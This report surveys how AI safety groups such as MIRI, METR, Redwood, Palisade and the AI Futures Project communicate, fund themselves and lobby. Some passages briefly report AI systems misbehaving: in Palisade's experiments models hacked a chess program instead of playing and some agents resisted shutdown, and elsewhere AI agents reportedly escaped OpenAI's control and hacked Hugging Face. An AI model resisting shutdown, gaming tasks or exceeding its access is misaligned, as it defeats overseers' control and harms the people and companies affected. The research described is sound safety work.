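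In its January update, MIRI set out three objectives. It would try to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain its view of the situation to a broad audience, and keep a portfolio of research. The communications work was mainly meant to support the policy objective. Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new order of priorities.

MIRI then changed its strategy more than the update had suggested. In January it still planned to expand its research team and continue its alignment programmes, but it closed the agent foundations team the same year. By the end of 2025 it said it was doing a small amount of in-house alignment research. Its technical governance research grew instead, so most of the research it still does supports its policy goal.

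### The communications plan of May 2024

Duleba published the detailed plan in May 2024. Its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, worldwide. She worried that lawmakers would compromise on ordinary legislation until it was ineffective, and thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI would ask governments and AI companies for the off-switch, its second-best goal. It would make its case bluntly, and Duleba had rejected advice to be more diplomatic.

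MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Because some of them lack the background to check MIRI's claims, it also wanted to reach the people they ask for advice, especially those with national security experience. It hoped to reach the general public because elected politicians want to please their voters. Most of the material for these groups would be introductory. MIRI also meant to keep talking to highly technical people, who were its strongest supporters and the best able to find mistakes in its arguments. It did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts, or think it had to.

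Duleba divided the material into "rock" content, which lasts for years and includes books, a website and explanatory articles, and "wave" content, which responds to the news, mostly in interviews and on social media. She imagined someone hearing about AI risk on a talk show, looking MIRI up, reading its website or a book, and then following it online and continuing to encounter the subject. This only works if people who look MIRI up find something good to read. MIRI found gaps at almost every stage and decided to start with durable content because it judged that investment there would bring the most benefit over time. It was considering a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

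The plan also listed things MIRI would not do. It would not invest in protests or other grass-roots advocacy, although some staff took part in protests as individuals. It would not focus on building demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, partly because it thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones. In both cases it thought other groups were better suited to the work and already doing it. MIRI also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous. It was already short of his time and energy, and hoped to find another spokesperson.

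### Building a communications team

For most of the previous decade, MIRI had hardly any communications staff. Mitchell Howe, one of the new writers, recalled in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the team started 2024 with two people, Duleba and Rob Bensinger. Bensinger had done the work largely by himself since 2014. Three more people joined by the end of April. Duleba wanted people who wrote very well, used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's view of AI. She found candidates with one or two of these qualities much more easily than candidates with all three.

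By spring, Duleba had concluded that disagreement about audiences was a major obstacle to finishing anything. Everyone at MIRI agreed that the world needed to halt AI development, but they disagreed about how to explain why. The senior staff had spent years arguing with clever, technical people and knew the many ways such people misunderstand MIRI's arguments. The new writers had taught hard ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. They settled some of this by talking, notably at a retreat in August, and tried to settle the rest by testing. One writer tried services for rapid message testing, while Duleba held long conversations with people whose familiarity with AI risk varied.

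The new website missed its planned 2024 launch dates. Changes of strategy and difficulties with web developers contributed, but Howe considered the writing the biggest problem. The staff made many false starts at texts that were both approachable and precise. In early 2025 they quietly launched the site with a plain-language explainer and a short briefing on extinction risk, which MIRI (2024) had dated September. When the explainer, *The Problem*, appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader called phrases such as "routinely blow humans out of the water" bombastic and wished the text had not exaggerated. Such readers want every qualification, which newcomers may find hard to get through, so the writers would have struggled to please both groups with one text.

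In 2023, journalists and podcasters wanted more interviews than MIRI's spokespeople could give. Demand fell in 2024, while the team was still recruiting and learning. Some of its members were disappointed by how little they had published, though they had expected to spend the year building capacity. They decided that in 2025 they would publish on time, even if they were a little dissatisfied with the wording. At the end of 2024, Duleba stopped managing the team so that she could work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

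MIRI's communications team focused on a single book in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, which was published in September and became a bestseller. By late 2025 the team had about seven full-time members, including the two authors. In a recruitment notice, MIRI (2025) said it hoped to hire two to eight more people within three months. The openings included a social media manager, someone to build a network of journalists and online creators, and an analyst to find out which messages were working. Most salaries would be between $80,000 and $160,000, though MIRI also invited national media figures worth a salary of $500,000 to get in touch.

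In March 2026, MIRI (2026) reported that its communications team had grown from five people to 13, a gain at the top of the range it had hoped for. The original five probably did not include Yudkowsky and Soares. Readers of the 2024 strategy had wondered whether staff recruited for technical research could learn to do communications. Some people did change jobs within MIRI, but the team grew mostly through new hires.

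### What the new strategy cost

The change did not at first require a larger budget. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, near the bottom of its recent range. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) estimated that it would spend $7.1 million in 2025, still less than in 2020, at the height of its research programme. Its median projection for 2026 was about $8 million, divided roughly as follows.

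| Part of the 2026 budget | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Research, mostly governance | $2.1 million | $0.2 million | $2.3 million |
| Operations | $1.3 million | $1.2 million | $2.6 million |

Outreach and research would therefore have almost equal staff costs, but outreach costs more overall because it needs far more money for projects. For example, MIRI spent much more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned.

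Large donations in 2020 and 2021 had let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser. Most of that money came in before anyone had proposed the new strategy, so MIRI had time to change direction without first persuading donors. Duleba had announced a fundraiser for 2024 in the plan, but MIRI put it off because it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had spent less than expected, and its investments had done well.

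MIRI didn't know whether its old supporters liked the new strategy. It saw some reason for optimism, because more people now took extinction from AI seriously, and because "we're nowhere near ready, so we shouldn't build it" is much easier to explain than agent foundations. If this optimism turned out to be wrong, MIRI expected to have to scale back drastically.

The first real test of the new strategy was MIRI's fundraiser in December 2025. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that individual donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added its full $1.6 million in matching money. The total of $3.4 million was 57 percent of the $6 million target. About 71 percent of the individual donations arrived on or after Christmas Day, and nearly a third on New Year's Eve. MIRI called it the largest fundraiser in its history and noted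 that cryptocurrency prices, which had boosted its donations in the past, were down.

Of the roughly 350 donors, 195 were new to MIRI and gave 38 percent of the money from individuals, an average of about $3,500 each. The 155 returning donors gave the other 62 percent, about $7,200 each. The new strategy attracted new donors and kept many old ones, but the figures don't show how many earlier supporters had stopped giving. MIRI also asked donors for considerable trust. In the online discussion, someone replying for MIRI said the plans for 2026 were so different from anything it had tried that, apart from the book, its past offered little guidance.

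In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, these gifts came to about seven times what all the individual donors had given in December. MIRI reported that the donations had roughly tripled its reserves. Ten years earlier, it had announced a gift of $300,000 as its second-largest ever. MIRI can now hire with confidence for several years, mostly because of two donors. The December results suggest that its wider base of supporters would not yet pay for a budget of $8 million a year.

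### From the book to late 2026

In 2025, as in 2023, people responded better than MIRI had expected. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, published before the book came out, admits that far more people might be willing to call the threat credible in public than its author had thought. In response, MIRI expanded its existing communications work.

MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to spend more time helping other people use what it had. Although its 2024 plan had started with durable content, it also launched a channel whose writers responded to the news seven days a week. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, MIRI acknowledged that long-time readers might be surprised to find the channel covering jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. It hoped that readers who came for subjects other than extinction would become more willing to consider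 its views on the long-term risks.

MIRI also moved closer to the kind of activism it had declined to invest in. In March 2026 it advertised a march in San Francisco at which Soares, its president, planned to speak, and it publicised another for July. A separate group, Stop the AI Race, organised the marches, but advertising a protest where its president planned to speak went further than having a few staff members attend in their free time. MIRI also asked its readers to urge their political representatives to support an international halt, which is ordinary grass-roots advocacy.

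AI risk received much more news coverage in September 2026. On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that had more than 170 million views by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AISN #81*. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. On 15 September Soares (2026) made MIRI's case in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, published online by Zeteo, which had invited a sceptic to write the opposing essay. On the book's anniversary the next day, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They looked back on a year in which AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's control and hacked other companies, and they offered 1,000 free electronic copies of the book.

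MIRI's autumn posts are mostly about policy. In one of them, *Meeting the moment*, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. In October, it also updated a memo that collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures as evidence that China might be willing to cooperate. In an interview for the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) ("If I am right, there will be no survivors"), Soares proposed that the United States and China treat advanced AI chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. Exame presented his book as his farewell to technical work after about a decade.

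MIRI has grown more influential but no more hopeful about how much time is left. In October, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. MIRI continued to recruit, and in November the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #193* that Zac Hill had joined.

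### How long MIRI took to respond

The table shows how long MIRI took to respond to some of the signals it received. The dates are of public events and announcements, so MIRI may have made decisions privately before then.

| Signal | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders lose hope in the 2017 research programme, December 2020 | Policy and communications come first, 2023 | More than two years |
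| Good reception of the Bankless interview and TIME article, February and March 2023 | Full-time communications manager, September 2023 | About six months |
| The same | Public announcement of the strategy, January 2024 | About ten months |
| The same | New website for newcomers, early 2025 | About two years |
| The same | Book, September 2025 | Two and a half years |
| Book becomes a bestseller, September 2025 | Communications team of 13, March 2026 | About six months |
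| Coxon resigns, 9 September 2026 | Soares's essay in Zeteo | Six days |

MIRI took more than two years to replace its failed research programme because it had no alternative it believed in. Once the public's response suggested one, MIRI began to reorganise within months. Most of the later delay came from hiring, agreeing on how to address an unfamiliar audience, and writing pieces that took a long time to complete.

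MIRI has to take such delays seriously because, in the autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers expected human-level AI in under ten years. The book took two and a half years. Some of that time probably made the later responses faster. When Zeteo's editor introduced Soares to readers in September 2026, he mentioned the bestseller right after "AI researcher".

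## How other independent organisations divide the work

MIRI moved from research to warning the public. Other independent groups have divided the work differently, mostly according to who they think must act. A laboratory that wants AI companies to adopt a safety method has to convince a few hundred specialists, while a group that wants a treaty has to convince governments, and probably voters.

### Research for specialists

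Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, studies how developers can use AI systems safely even if some of those systems are working against them. To succeed, Redwood has to convince engineers and managers at a handful of companies, and it doesn't need to reach most voters. But it has little leverage if the companies decide a precaution costs too much.

Redwood Research rarely takes an official position on how likely a catastrophe is. Instead, its researchers publish personal forecasts. In one, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author expected that events would clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by mid-2027, and that AI might by then have roughly doubled the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a skilled human can.) Personal forecasts let colleagues who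 disagree about the odds publish without first agreeing on a number.

Other research institutes also talk mainly to people who can use technical findings. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists studies of AI-enabled coups and of whether people could make deals with misaligned AI systems. It also lists plans to help AI companies adopt safeguards against power grabs. FAR.AI, another Berkeley institute, runs events that have brought together thousands of researchers and policymakers, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

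Redwood's funding gives it little reason to seek a wider audience. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.3 million for general support in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, a database of grants. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since raised its support to roughly $35 million a year. With a donor that large, Redwood doesn't need thousands of small ones, but it depends heavily on that donor's opinion of its research. This kind of dependence is one reason FAR.AI says that having several funders protects its independence.

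Redwood still made the news in 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Redwood's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists their August report first in its highlighted research and displays a row of press headlines about it. The investigators didn't need to campaign for attention because reporters already wanted to know what had happened.

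### How METR's measurements became public evidence

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) does research that it wants outsiders to use. It says that people could lose control of AI systems without meaning to, because decision-makers miss the danger or fail to coordinate against it. Events might then move too fast for anyone to respond. METR concludes that the world needs evidence-backed early warnings from institutions independent of AI companies. One staff member has described its approach as boring and neutral, and as trying to explain rather than persuade.

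Its best-known result is the time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR's researchers collected software tasks and hired expert programmers to do them, recording how long each took. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

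METR plotted the horizons of successive models and found that they had doubled about every seven months over six years. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says the doubling time has more recently fallen to three or four months. It describes the horizon as the length of task an agent can complete "reliably", which overstates a measure that requires success only half the time.

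The chart reached a large audience partly because anyone can understand a rising line. Investors and AI researchers study it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher scores. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay whose author wrote one of METR's test tasks, quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia who called agents' performance on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on. They projected that agents would reliably handle a day of expert work by 2028 and a year of it by 2034. A working year is about 250 working days, so going from a day to a year takes about eight doublings. That would take nearly five years if each doubling takes seven months, or less than three years if each takes four. The projection also assumes that a trend in software tasks will continue and apply to other work.

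METR's staff have been fairly open about how little the chart can show. METR (2026) notes that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two, so their selection could be biased even if they try to be fair. A freelance programming job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but when OpenAI tested models on such jobs, price did not predict whether a model would succeed. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The task topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to.

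In its notes on scientific communication, METR (2025) says that many readers thought the trend covered every kind of task. METR was only comfortable making claims about software tasks that an algorithm can score. It explained this at length in its paper but wished it had been clearer in the blog post.

A harder problem is that accurate evidence can help people METR is not trying to help. *Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that METR's time horizon chart is more useful to investors and AI companies than to the general public, and has probably brought more venture funding into AI. It compares the chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, which chip companies came to treat as a schedule they had to keep. The author would prefer research that implies a recommendation, such as tests of how easily people can monitor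 a model, but concedes that governments seem to learn from the time horizon.

A METR staff member answered a similar complaint in an online discussion. The staff member wrote that companies already believe AI could soon improve itself and are explicitly aiming for that, but the public doesn't believe it, so publication mainly informs the public. METR had also tried not to encourage a contest, for example by not publishing a leaderboard. This is a good answer about companies, since OpenAI hardly needs METR to find out what its own models can do. It is a weaker answer about investors, who lack that inside knowledge.

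### Reporting a result that weakens the warning

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without them. The developers were 19 percent slower with the tools, but they estimated that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

METR's staff then had to choose a headline. Many thought AI was advancing quickly and humanity was unprepared for it, and they expected readers to conclude too much from the slowdown. They considered leading with the developers' mistaken estimates instead. That finding was statistically stronger, since the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero, and it seemed more likely to hold in other settings. But if METR was itself overestimating AI, a headline chosen to protect its view would mislead people. METR put the slowdown in the title of the main chart and used the remaining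 space for context, such as the developers' experience and the size of their projects.

Sceptics cited METR's trial as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. In a 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20 percent faster. Publishing the trial gave METR's opponents a good argument for several months, but it probably also made METR's alarming results easier to believe, because readers have seen it publish reassuring ones too.

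METR says it avoids building tests that it expects to trigger strong emotional reactions but considers meaningless. It accepts that communication closer to advocacy may have a place, but it generally puts accuracy first, even when this reduces its influence.

### METR's money and its independence

METR's claim to neutrality depends partly on who funds it. It has never accepted money from AI companies, although they give it substantial free use of their models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it would accept donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier AI company.

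Philanthropy has more than replaced that money. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative based at TED, the conference organisation. A year later, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It was still struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

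METR has also widened its work beyond its earlier focus on what AI agents can do, and now studies whether they might act against people's intentions and whether anyone would notice. It reviews Anthropic's risk reports and has tested OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents. On 30 September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the Hugging Face incident to the US Senate. METR therefore reaches lawmakers, as campaign groups want to, but does so with an investigation that lawmakers want to hear about.

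As METR became more prominent, its funding attracted more suspicion. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered a September 2026 post, seen nearly five million times, alleging that Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund foundations that support METR. Protos had not checked the allegation. Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds the entire stake and that he gets no personal benefit from it. METR's website does not name him or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, whose original donors are hard to trace.

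### Palisade Research's demonstrations

Palisade Research builds demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public. In one experiment, it told language models to beat a strong chess program, and some hacked the game's software instead of playing better. Palisade Research also reports that some AI agents resisted shutdown even when instructed to allow it. Outlets including The Wall Street Journal, Fox News and BBC Newshour covered these results.

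A demonstration is easier to remember than a trend line but has a narrower scope. It can show that a model is capable of cheating, but it provides little evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use. The researchers also choose the situation, and a small change in wording may alter the outcome. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for instance, repeated the shutdown test and found that models complied once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. Palisade then tested clearer instructions and reported that some models still resisted. These follow-ups improved the experiment, but many people who saw the first headlines presumably never heard about them.

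In *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, research lead Dmitrii Volkov recalls a viral Twitter thread that accused the group of making extraordinary claims. The thread's author retracted the accusation after Palisade shared its data with them. Volkov says that many AI papers appear without code or data and that researchers commonly publish transcripts of only a few selected runs.

Palisade has an outside service record every exchange with a model, so that its staff can't alter the record afterwards. It keeps all the experimental data in one shared repository and generates the charts and the paper from it automatically. A reader with access can trace any number in a chart back to the individual scores and then to the original transcripts. This is good protection against invented or selectively reported runs. It does not prevent researchers from choosing an experiment because they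 expect a dramatic result, and a group with Palisade's audience has an obvious incentive to do so.

### From *AI 2027* to a recommendation

The AI Futures Project reached more people with a scenario than most institutes do with experiments. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. Readers choose between two endings, and the appendices contain forecasts of AI progress. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario's millions of readers included Vice President Vance.

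A scenario has to commit to details that its authors consider unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the authors gave perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular kind of goal the AIs acquire in the story. A plot with five independent turns, each with a 50 percent chance, has about a 3 percent chance of happening in full. The details help readers see how one event might lead to another, but they can also make the story feel more probable than its authors think it is.

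The year in the title caused most of the confusion. The authors thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for AGI, which is different from thinking AGI would probably arrive by then. As an invented example, suppose someone gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 10 percent in each of the next three years, and 8 percent in 2031. The most likely year is 2027, but the total first passes 50 percent in 2031, the median year.

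When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 these had moved to the end of 2030 and to 2035. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027, and some compared the old most likely year with a new median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected the articles but admitted that the project had not displayed the old medians very prominently. The project had also conceded to an earlier critic that a graph it had tweeted did not closely represent its model's typical output.

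One critic thought the title had sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. Others replied that no alternative would have drawn as many readers, and that anyone who believes timelines are that short ought to say so loudly. Kokotajlo has since said he would have preferred *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. A less memorable title might have reduced both the readership and the misunderstanding, by unknown amounts.

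In July 2026 the group moved from forecasting to advice. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its new scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research under a deal that each can verify, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the researchers' view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare. A reader of the announcement objected that the plan seems to assume politicians will have accepted the AI safety community's whole picture by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the companies. The group had spent a year working out the steps of a slowdown, but it is much harder to research whether anyone in power will want to take them.

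### What American charity law allows

501(c)(3) charities face one of two limits on lobbying. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a phrase Congress never defined precisely. A charity can instead choose a limit based on its spending. This lets it use 20 percent of its first $500,000 in spending for lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million in total. At most a quarter of this allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, in which the charity asks members of the public to contact lawmakers about a bill.

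| Charity's yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Of which grassroots | Limit as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $175,000 | $43,750 | 17.5% |
| $2 million | $250,000 | $62,500 | 12.5% |
| $8 million | $550,000 | $137,500 | 6.9% |
| $30 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 3.3% |

The $8 million row is close to MIRI's projected budget for 2026. The limit stops rising once a charity spends $17 million, so it restricts large charities much more than small ones. Because the test counts only money, unpaid volunteers can lobby on a charity's behalf while using almost none of its allowance.

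Warnings that take no position on specific legislation usually don't count towards the limit, so a charity can spend its whole budget on them. The law also exempts research that presents the facts fully and fairly, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, as long as it doesn't directly urge readers to act.

A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation can lobby for its mission without a spending limit, and can do some election work as long as it is not the main activity. Its donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable donations, and private foundations face tight restrictions on paying for lobbying. An organisation that wants both tax-deductible donations for research and the freedom to lobby for bills therefore has good reason to set up two legal entities.

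### Separate bodies for research and advocacy

The Center for AI Safety, which began in 2022, combines research with fieldbuilding and advocacy. It says it does so because safety work lags behind AI development. It later added a 501(c)(4) Action Fund to lobby. In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

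Having two bodies lets a donor support the research without funding work on the bill, SB 1047. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave the research charity general support in 2022 and 2023. But the two bodies still shared a reputation. During the fight over SB 1047, opponents pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the research charity's director, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might profit from the bill. He announced that he would give up his shares.

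Conjecture and ControlAI, both from London, divided the work for reasons other than American charity law, since a company can lobby without becoming a charity. Conjecture is an alignment research company that raised money from technology investors in 2022. A company that calls for strict rules on its competitors looks self-interested, and Conjecture's investors did not fund it to run a political campaign. ControlAI, a nonprofit led by Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, can ask lawmakers and the public for support without having a product to sell.

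ControlAI has changed its subject more than its method. It campaigned on the rules for general-purpose AI models in 2023 and on deepfakes in 2024, then focused on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. In its 2025 plan, it proposed briefing as many lawmakers as possible directly, because it believed most had never heard the case for this risk. Its staff have since met lawmakers in several countries. ControlAI can do this work without doing its own research first, but it relies on other people's research when lawmakers ask for evidence.

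### Campaigning first

The Future of Life Institute began by supporting research. In 2015 it published an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial, and it gave about $7 million, most of it donated by Elon Musk, to 37 research projects. In 2023 it published another open letter, which asked AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

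In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It wanted developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules that independent experts could audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not pause quickly. It argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

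No major developer paused. Musk signed the letter, then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Compliance would have been easy to check, since the letter specified which model marked the limit and how long the pause should last. But the request also gave each company an excuse not to pause, because none wanted to stop while its rivals continued.

In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. More than 100,000 people later added their names. The new demand was stronger because it had no end date, but less exact because it did not specify how a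 regulator would recognise an attempt to build superintelligence or who would judge whether scientists agreed. This vagueness probably made it easier for people with very different politics to sign.

A single gift made it easier for the institute to campaign. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then valued at about $665 million. With that money, the institute could antagonise AI companies and did not need other funders' approval. The gift made the campaign affordable, but it came two years before the pause letter, so it does not explain why the institute chose to campaign.

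PauseAI has far less money and relies mostly on volunteers. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, and it held its first protest that May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful systems until developers can make them safe. PauseAI campaigns publicly because it believes that companies in a race will not stop by themselves, and that governments will not make them stop unless enough citizens demand it. A sister organisation, PauseAI US, is an American charity, so it must stay within the lobbying limit.

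PauseAI's central demand has changed little, but its volunteers now do more conventional political work alongside the protests. In 2025 they organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety testing. Small donations and volunteer time suit this approach because local groups need many committed people more than they need highly paid specialists.

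### What funders say they pay for

Coefficient Giving tends to describe its AI safety grants as support for research. In a call for proposals issued under its old name, it listed 21 areas of technical research it wanted to fund (Open Philanthropy, 2025). It starred its favourites, set a high bar for some others, and encouraged applicants who were considering several topics to pick a starred one. The call did not offer funding for campaign work.

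Open Philanthropy's grants can still pay for public communication. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* records a $2.1 million grant from Open Philanthropy to Palisade. The stated reason is that Palisade studies how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion could affect the risk of catastrophe. That reason doesn't mention Palisade's audience of policymakers and the public, but general support can pay for briefings in Washington as well as experiments.

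The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a broader stated purpose, humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. Several recommenders assess the applicants, and the fund's donors decide how much to give. EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*, part of an automatically compiled wiki and so not very reliable, puts the fund's 2025 round at $34.3 million and the share for AI safety at 86 percent. The fund has given grants to organisations as different as MIRI and METR.

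The fund also offers matching pledges. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $120,000 outright and another $428,000 in matching money. METR could collect the matching money, 78 percent of the total, only by raising money from other donors, as MIRI had to do for its match. Such pledges favour better-known organisations, which makes a public profile useful even to a research group.

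Funders may choose among organisations more than they change what those organisations do. Redwood would probably do technical research whoever funded it, and PauseAI would presumably still protest without funders. Funding more clearly affects which groups can continue. The Center for AI Policy, which urged Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, appealed publicly for donations in 2025 because it could not raise enough from the field's usual funders. Its head argued that people worried about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research. Its founder, Thomas Larsen, had earlier done safety research at MIRI. He is now the lead author of *AI 2040* at the AI Futures Project, which gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor.

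## Alignment researchers who work at AI companies

Independent institutes decide for themselves how to describe the risk. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic work for companies that sell AI, and the companies' investors, lawyers and press offices may limit what they can say publicly. But these researchers can study the strongest models before release and report problems to the people who train them. A researcher who resigns to speak freely loses both advantages, and the company may replace her with someone less worried about the risk.

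An alignment researcher at an AI company has to consider that readers may mistake her personal estimate of the risk for the company's position, or a careful company statement for a summary of what the staff believe.

### Anthropic's explanation of itself in 2023

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. At first it followed the motto "show, don't tell", publishing safety research and saying less about its wider views. In March 2023 it set out its beliefs and strategy in *Core views on AI safety*, explaining that more people had become aware of AI progress and that it seemed a good time to do so. MIRI responded to the same surge of interest by calling for a halt, while Anthropic wanted public and private institutions to support safety research.

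Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to reliably behave well, and that the results could be catastrophic. It described three scenarios rather than giving a probability. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are mostly good enough, and the main dangers are misuse and economic upheaval. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenario, where it thought safety work would make the most difference.

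Anthropic promised that in a pessimistic scenario, where safety techniques could not work, it would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm". It would therefore do the research first and use the results to decide whether a warning was necessary. A warning based on experiments with the strongest models would be hard to dismiss. But Anthropic did not specify which results would count as failure, or who would decide. It also admitted that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, in which case the evidence could arrive too late.

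Matuschak complains in his reading notes, *Anthropic*, that he found no discussion of the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders, and current or former employees, although all of them would have strong reasons to speed up.

### Contracts, confidentiality and equity

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he thought he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat could still have kept people quiet. The company then released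 most former employees from the promise.

Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its agreements with former employees had forbidden them to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce that ban against people with safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way of reporting concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the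 risks they worried about were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 has since given some safety staff protection when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors, but it does not give them a similar right to tell a newspaper.

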